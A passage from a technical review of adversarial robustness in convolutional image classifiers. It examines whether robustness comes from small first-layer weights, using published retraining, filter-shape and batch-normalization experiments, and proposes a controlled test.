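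These problems affect the comparison between layers less than they affect the absolute scores. Adding the second and third layers to the penalty raised accuracy by one to three points under most attacks and lowered it by two under the strongest, where the runs varied by five to seven points. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first layer. That may be true of this penalty, but they never applied it to the second or third layer alone. Penalizing the first layer also brought the second layer's features partly into line with their gradients, with a cosine of 0.42 on the training images, so even the first-layer run changed more than one layer.

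Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, compared a weight penalty with an input-gradient penalty. This is close to the comparison needed here, but they applied each penalty to the whole network and combined it with adversarial training. They judged each defence mainly by its accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

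| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.13% | 61.25% | 43.75% | 47.82% |
| Adversarial training with weight penalty | 87.81% | 18.44% | 87.50% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with gradient penalty | 9.38% | 9.38% | 9.38% | 9.38% |

The weight-penalized network lost only 0.31 points of accuracy under PGD, and Pham and colleagues present such results as evidence of strong robustness. But BIM, which is almost the same attack, reduced its accuracy to zero, and FGSM did more damage to it than to the undefended network. The PGD test must have been much weaker than standard PGD. One possible reason is that their formula for PGD training images takes a single small step instead of many. The undefended network's 43.75% accuracy under PGD also suggests a weak test, because Pham and colleagues state a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, whereas Amini and colleagues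 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero with PGD at 4/255.

The gradient-penalized network's accuracy didn't drop under attack because it was already only 9.38%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Five of the six architectures tested ended up at that level on CIFAR-10. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the low accuracy and suggest using such networks to detect attacks, but a network with the same accuracy on clean and attacked images seems poorly suited to that. The penalty, at a strength of 1, was probably too strong for the networks to learn, so the study can't show which penalty gives more robustness.

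### Shrinking all the weights during PGD training

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023) tested weight size more reliably in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. They penalized the whole network during seven-step PGD training to prevent robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, which develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy on new images declines late in training while it keeps improving on the training images. Stronger weight decay reduced robust overfitting but also made it harder for the network to fit the training data.

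Their method changes the strength of weight decay at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|_2}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The decay gets stronger as the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights grows, so the size of the penalty's gradient stays in a fixed ratio to the size of the loss gradient. Ghiasi and colleagues compared this varying decay with the best constant strength they could find for each dataset, measuring robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255.

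| Dataset | Weight norm, constant | Weight norm, adaptive | AutoAttack, constant | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.58 | 7.11 | 45.19% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.32 | 13.41 | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.62 | 15.01 | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | 102.11 | 5.39 | 44.16% | 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.39 | 9.05 | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 19.94 | 13.87 | 32.35% | 39.22% |

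On all six datasets, the weights became smaller and the network became more robust. Accuracy on clean images also improved on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 84.31% to 87.08%.

However, the size of the reduction in weight norm doesn't predict the size of the gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by about three points. On Flowers the norm fell by a factor of 1.4 and robust accuracy rose by almost seven points. The datasets differ in many ways, so the two needn't match closely, but this pattern fits better with weight decay improving how the networks train than with small weights directly blocking attacks. Batch normalization also makes the weight norms of these networks hard to interpret.

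The experiment gives some support to the view that adversarial training acts as a penalty on weights, because a better weight penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points under a strong attack. But PGD training provided most of the robustness in both columns. The penalty also covered every layer, so the experiment gives no reason to single out the first.

### A test that would separate the accounts

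A five-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations and no batch normalization, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, would be enough for the missing experiment. Each run would apply an L1 or L2 penalty to one layer. Testing every layer with both penalties, at eight strengths and from five random starting points, would take 400 runs. If each run took five minutes, one graphics card could finish them all in about a day and a half.

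Several details would decide whether the results mean anything:

- **Matched clean accuracy.** The same penalty strength can be mild in one layer and crippling in another, because layers differ in size and in the scale of their weights. The comparison should use the strength at which each layer's penalty lowers clean accuracy by the same amount, say two points. Without this step, a layer could look important merely because its penalty was stronger.
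- **Norms of every layer.** Recording the L1 norm, L2 norm and largest singular value of each layer throughout training would show whether the other layers grew to compensate, as the last layer did in Yang and colleagues' XOR networks.
- **Input gradients that allow for confidence.** Since confidence alone can shrink the gradient of the loss, a better measure is the gap between the two highest scores divided by the L1 norm of that gap's gradient. To first order, this is the maximum-norm distance to the boundary between those two classes.
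- **More than one attack.** FGSM at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would test the claim about FGSM itself. PGD with many steps and restarts, plus Square Attack, would reveal whether any gain under FGSM was real.
- **Reference networks.** The same network should also be trained with no penalty, with equal weight decay on every layer, with an input-gradient penalty and with PGD.

Two more sets of runs would test for compensation. The first would train for four times as long. If the gain from a first-layer penalty depends on the other layers compensating slowly, it should shrink with the extra time. The second would reset the norm of every unpenalized layer to its starting value after each step, so those layers couldn't grow. If a first-layer penalty helped much more in these runs than in the ordinary ones, growth in the later layers must normally cancel much of its effect. Repeating the runs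 with batch normalization would show how much of the result carries over to the networks people actually use.

The results would be clearest in a plot of each network's accuracy under attack against its input-gradient measure. If the networks fall on one curve whichever layer was penalised, the input gradient explains their robustness, and penalising the first layer is only one of several ways to reduce that gradient. If the networks with a penalised first layer lie above the curve, penalising that layer improves robustness in a way the gradient measure doesn't capture. If the PGD-trained networks lie above all the others, and the gap widens as the attack budget grows, adversarial training does something that neither kind of penalty can reproduce.

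## Where robustness sits in adversarially trained networks

Another way to study the first-layer question is to examine networks that are already robust. If their robustness came from small first-layer weights, the first layer should matter more than any other, and its weights should be smaller than in ordinary networks. Several groups have tested the first prediction by retraining parts of robust networks, but there is much less evidence on the second.

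### Replacing one layer of a robust network

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) trained a ResNet and a VGG (a plainer stack of convolutions) on CIFAR-10, either normally or with PGD at 8/255. They then froze some layers, reset the rest to random values, and retrained those by either method. The table shows how the ResNet performed against a 100-step PGD attack when they treated its first convolution differently from the other layers.

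| First convolution | Other layers | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 84.01% | 48.38% |
| Ordinary, frozen | Then trained adversarially | 84.36% | 47.59% |
| Then retrained normally | Adversarial, frozen | 85.58% | 14.09% |
| Adversarial, frozen | Then trained normally | 93.85% | 0.00% |
| Then retrained adversarially | Ordinary, frozen | 58.34% | 0.44% |

The second row shows that a network can be almost fully robust with a first convolution that was never trained on adversarial examples, even though the third row suggests that the first layer is crucial. In the third row, robust accuracy fell by 34 points when that layer was retrained normally. Resetting the layer did not cause the drop, because retraining it adversarially brought accuracy back to 48.14%.

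These results are compatible because the later layers could adapt to the existing first layer in the second row but not in the third. In the third row, they were fixed after being trained to work with a first layer that handled attacks in a particular way. Retraining one layer of a finished network therefore measures how much the other layers depend on it, not how much robustness only that layer can supply.

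The second row is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from small first-layer weights, because those weights kept their size from ordinary training. The batch normalization after the convolution could still have scaled its output down. But when Bakiskan and colleagues also froze that layer's learned scale and shift, robust accuracy was still 47.11%. The VGG gave a similar result, with 41.93% for a frozen first convolution from ordinary training and 42.44% for an adversarially trained one.

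The first convolution was not the most sensitive layer in either network. In the ResNet, normal retraining of the first, second or third convolution alone left robust accuracies of 14.09%, 15.99% and 13.40%. In the VGG, it left 11.62%, 2.14% and 9.50%, so the second convolution mattered most. Late layers mattered much less, with retraining of the ResNet's last convolution leaving 39.17%. The general claim that early layers matter more is well supported, but the first convolution is not special for being the one layer that multiplies the pixels.

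### How far the early layers extend

Freezing longer runs of layers shows more clearly where the early part of the network ends. The ResNet has four stages after its first convolution. In the table, the frozen layers come from one kind of training and all later layers from the other.

| Frozen layers | Frozen ordinary, rest adversarial | Frozen adversarial, rest ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 47.59% | 0.00% |
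| Up to the end of stage 1 | 43.10% | 1.43% |
| Up to the end of stage 2 | 17.45% | 12.47% |
| Up to the end of stage 3 | did not learn | 29.34% |
| All but the final layer | did not learn | 45.05% |

Adversarially training the later stages can make up for a normally trained first stage, with a loss of about five points, but not for two normally trained stages. Robust early layers are not enough either, since normal training of the last stage gave only 29.34% when the first three stages were adversarially trained and frozen.

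The order of training also matters. When Bakiskan and colleagues instead froze an ordinary last stage and trained everything before it adversarially, the network reached 45.81%. Both networks had adversarially trained early layers and an ordinary last stage, but in the second network the early layers had adapted to that last stage. Some of the robustness therefore depends on how the layers work together and can't be found by examining any single layer's weights.

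Bakiskan and colleagues ran each combination only once. They rely mainly on the loss under attack because accuracy is near zero in many of the combinations, but the accuracies are a better guide. The early layers look more powerful when judged by loss, since adversarial training of the first convolution and stage 1 cut it from 38 to 20. But a loss of 20 still corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for the correct class, and halving all of a network's scores would reduce a loss of 38 by about as much without changing any prediction.

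Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, used a similar method on two ResNets and two VGGs, each divided into six modules. On CIFAR-10, retraining the first two modules non-adversarially removed a network's robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. They also tried every combination of adversarially and normally trained modules in a ResNet-18, and robustness typically dropped when the early modules were normally trained.

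They then moved the boundary through the ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer gave the largest single gain, but later layers kept adding to it until about the seventh. On ImageNet, the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also contributed a lot, which they attribute partly to the early modules having only a small share of the parameters.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that adversarially retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. The 17.45% in the table is consistent with the claim that retraining is necessary for a group of early layers on CIFAR-10. That claim is wrong for the first layer alone, at least in Bakiskan and colleagues' networks.

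The early layers probably matter because a perturbation can grow as it passes through the network. Bakiskan and colleagues measured this growth by dividing the change in each layer's output under attack by the size of its clean output, much as Khalooei and colleagues did to choose which layer to penalize. This ratio grew quickly from layer to layer in ordinary networks but stayed limited in adversarially trained ones, and the gap widened fastest in the early layers. Smaller weights can't explain the gap, because scaling the weights doesn't change the ratio, at least without offsets. The early layers of a robust network must respond less to the attack relative to their response to the image.

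Early layers also seem to be where FGSM training goes wrong. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the early layers become distorted sooner and more severely than the later ones during the collapse. They attribute this to shortcuts that defeat a single-step attack without making the network robust. They prevent the collapse by perturbing the weights during training, with amounts that differ between layers.

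### Size and shape of the filters

A filter's weights can change in size, when all of them are multiplied by the same number, or in shape, when their proportions change. Only a change in size fits the simplest version of the weight-penalty account.

The largest comparison of filters covers only their shape. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench, which together contain more than 600 million 3 × 3 filters, with ordinary models of the same architectures. They first divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, which removes any difference in size. For example, the filters $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ both become $(0.75, 1)$.

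The filter shapes of robust and ordinary models differed most in the first convolution and the deepest layers, and fairly little in between. On the CIFAR datasets, the deep-layer differences peaked in the last fifth of the network. The overall divergence score was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The ImageNet score excludes the first layers, whose filters are larger than 3 × 3. The robust models' filters were also more varied. A single pattern accounted for 39% of the variation among them, compared with 67% among ordinary filters.

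In the first layer, almost all the robust models had many filters that add up the colour channels at a single pixel and largely ignore its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, followed by a ReLU, act as thresholds that remove small perturbations. For example, if a filter's weights sum to 1 and its offset is −0.5, a pixel with brightness 0.40 in every channel gives −0.10 before the ReLU. An attack of 8/255 can raise this only to about −0.07, so the ReLU still outputs zero and the perturbation is removed. At a pixel with brightness 0.80, the value is positive and the perturbation passes through in full.

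This protection doesn't depend on small weights. If the weights and the offset were ten times larger, the unit would still be off at the darker pixel, before and after the attack. Gavrikov and Keuper checked the idea by plotting some of these filters' responses in one robust network. The perturbation vanished from parts of the image, such as the animal or the background, but they didn't test how much of the network's accuracy under attack comes from this.

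Adversarial training had a similar effect on sparsity, the share of a layer's filters with weights close to zero. Robust models generally had fewer such filters than ordinary ones, whereas an L1 penalty would be expected to produce more. The first and deepest layers were partial exceptions. "Close to zero" here means relative to the layer's largest weight, so this measure also gives little information about the weights' absolute size.

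Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, also removed the effect of weight size. They used a network in which each unit, even in deep layers, switches on or off according to which side of a flat boundary the image lies on. The image's distance from that boundary is the unit's weighted sum divided by the length of its weight vector, so shrinking the weights and offset by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In networks trained with PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boundaries were generally further from the images than in ordinary networks, and attacks flipped fewer units. In a small two-dimensional example, the boundaries moved further from the data in deeper layers than in the first.

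A change in the size of a filter's weights is hard to separate by eye from a change in the filter's shape. In Goodfellow and colleagues' pictures of first-layer weights from their MNIST networks, the adversarially trained filters are more localized, with the large weights concentrated in a small part of the image. How this change in shape affects size depends on the norm. A filter with 100 weights of 0.1 has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 10. One with four weights of 0.5 has the same L2 norm but an L1 norm of 2, so FGSM can shift its output by only a fifth as much. More localized filters are therefore consistent with an L1 version of the weight-penalty account, but they don't show that adversarial training made the weights smaller overall.

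The obvious check is to compare the norms of first-layer weights in robust and ordinary networks, but Bakiskan and colleagues, Siddiqui and Breuel, and Gavrikov and Keuper don't report these norms. Bakiskan and colleagues looked for differences in the structure of the weights, but found no pattern that held for both of their architectures. In a network with batch normalization, the raw norms would mean little because the normalization cancels them. A useful comparison would first multiply each filter by the scale that the normalization applies to it.

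### A first layer designed to filter out attacks

If the first layer's shape matters, a better design might provide some robustness without adversarial training. Suresh and colleagues replaced the first layer of several networks with one that has larger filters (15 × 15 instead of 3 × 3), more of them (256 instead of as few as 16), and 5 × 5 max pooling. In a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10, this change raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.41% to 55.14% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.26% to 83.09%.

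These results are for a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and are less impressive beside those of other networks at similar budgets. The ordinary network that Amini and colleagues attacked with PGD kept 49% at 1/255 with no defence, and Finlay and Oberman's PGD-trained network kept 83% at 2/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-20 that Suresh and colleagues use for comparison scored only 36.47% under AutoAttack, so it is easy to beat. Still, the network improved greatly over the same network with its original first layer, and AutoAttack's gradient-free component makes it unlikely that masked gradients explain all of the improvement.

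They also tested each change separately. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under 40-step PGD at 1/255.

| Change to the first layer | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.26% | 27.22% |
| More filters | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| Max-pooling | 88.35% | 45.37% |
| Larger filters | 85.68% | 45.54% |
| Larger filters and more of them | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| Larger filters and max-pooling | 80.99% | 51.71% |
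| All three | 83.09% | 59.93% |

None of these changes is a method for shrinking weights. Max-pooling has no weights, yet adding it alone raised PGD accuracy by 18 points. It keeps only the largest value in each area, so changing the other values has no effect unless one of them becomes the largest.

A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and a 15 × 15 filter has 675. With the usual initialization, the individual weights in the larger filter are typically one-fifth as large at the start, but there are 25 times as many, so the filter's L1 norm starts out five times as large. If small L1 norms protected the network, larger filters would make it less robust, unless training reversed the increase. Using 16 times as many filters adds still more weights.

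A large filter can help by averaging out fine patterns. Under the chessboard attack described earlier, the output of a 3 × 3 averaging filter changes by $\epsilon/9$, while that of a 15 × 15 one changes by only $\epsilon/225$, although both have an L1 norm of 1. This agrees with Suresh and colleagues' finding that the new layer weakens the high-frequency part of the perturbation.

Their measure of noise removal is less useful here. It compares the change in the network's features with the peak brightness of the input image, so a network could improve its score just by scaling all its features down.

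On ImageNet, networks with this design were still vulnerable without adversarial training. With single-step adversarial training at 4/255, the design reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.05% for the original first layer with the same kind of training. The original network scored 26.17% under PGD, so its much lower accuracy under AutoAttack suggests that its training had gone wrong. The new layer may have helped mainly by preventing this failure, as the first-layer penalty did in FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

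### Fragile layers behind a robust front

The later layers of a robust network can be fragile. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked PGD-trained networks by running PGD on a hidden layer's output instead of on the image. They limited the perturbation based on how much normal adversarial examples change that layer. The layers after the attacked one were less robust than the whole network on every dataset they tried. Accuracy generally fell as they moved the attack deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

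A real attacker can change only the image, and may be unable to produce many of these hidden-layer changes that way. A robust network can therefore have fragile later layers if its earlier layers keep harmful changes from reaching them. This supports the view that early layers provide much of the protection.

Kumari and colleagues also estimated how steeply the output changes near each test image by adding small amounts of noise. Adversarial training lowered the slope for the whole network but did not consistently lower it for the later layers taken separately. Either the early layers pass on less of the perturbation, or what they pass on lies outside the directions to which the later layers are most sensitive. These estimates are rough because random noise can miss the steepest directions.

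Training the later layers against attacks on a hidden layer made the whole network more robust. Kumari and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it for two more epochs on attacks against both the image and its eleventh layer. Accuracy under 100-step PGD reached 53.04%, compared with 46.19% after two more epochs of standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Adding random noise to the hidden layer did not produce a similar gain. The gain grew as they attacked deeper layers, then shrank near the output. They didn't use AutoAttack, but the improvement also appeared under attacks that don't need the network's gradients.

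By this test, the most important layer is well past the middle of the network. This is consistent with the retraining experiments, which treat a layer as important if spoiling it does a lot of damage, whereas this test looks for layers where improvement would help most. Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, use "critical" in this second sense, for layers that mostly learn features an attacker can exploit. Fine-tuning only those layers, and reselecting them during training, raised both clean and robust accuracy by more than two points. Gavrikov and Keuper instead single out layers whose filters change shape under adversarial training. A layer can rank highly on any of these measures without having small weights.

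### Robustness without changing the convolutions

Another test is to adversarially train only the batch normalization layers, leaving every convolution as ordinary training made it. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, did this with PGD training on an ordinary ResNet-20 already trained on CIFAR-10, whose batch normalization layers hold 0.15% of the parameters. The table gives accuracies converted from their error rates, with AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 images.

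| What PGD training could change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored averages only | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| Scales and shifts only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Averages, scales and shifts | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus the first convolution and final layer | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| Everything, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Averages, scales and shifts, with random convolutions | 56.7% | 2.0% |

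The network reached 71% of the robust accuracy of full PGD training without any change to its convolutional weights, though it lost a lot of clean accuracy. Also training the first convolution and the final layer added only about two points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. If the first layer's weights were the main source of robustness, training them should have helped much more.

Walter and colleagues think the batch normalization layers switch off some of the features that attacks exploit. The last row fits this explanation, since the same training achieved almost nothing when the convolutions were random and gave those layers no useful features to select. The remaining gap to full PGD training suggests that a fully robust network also needs features that ordinary training doesn't learn.

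This experiment doesn't completely exclude a change in size. Batch normalization multiplies a filter's output by $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\sigma$ the stored standard deviation, so a smaller ratio has the same effect as smaller weights. Walter and colleagues found that the scales moved slightly closer to zero in most layers. But the standard deviations shrank too, and if both halve, the ratio doesn't change. The average ratio fell by 0.177 across the layers, and the fall was not confined to the first layer. Because the ratio can be negative, a lower average doesn't necessarily mean a smaller size.

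Zeise and Vlaar's *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* applies the partial-training approach to batch normalization layers, varying how they are optimized during adversarial training. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, normal retraining of only the first batch normalization layer, which has one scale and one shift per filter, lowered robust accuracy from about 48% to 34.92%. The first convolution's weights stayed as PGD training had left them, so the drop must have come from a change in how strongly each filter's output was weighted or in the threshold at which its units activated.
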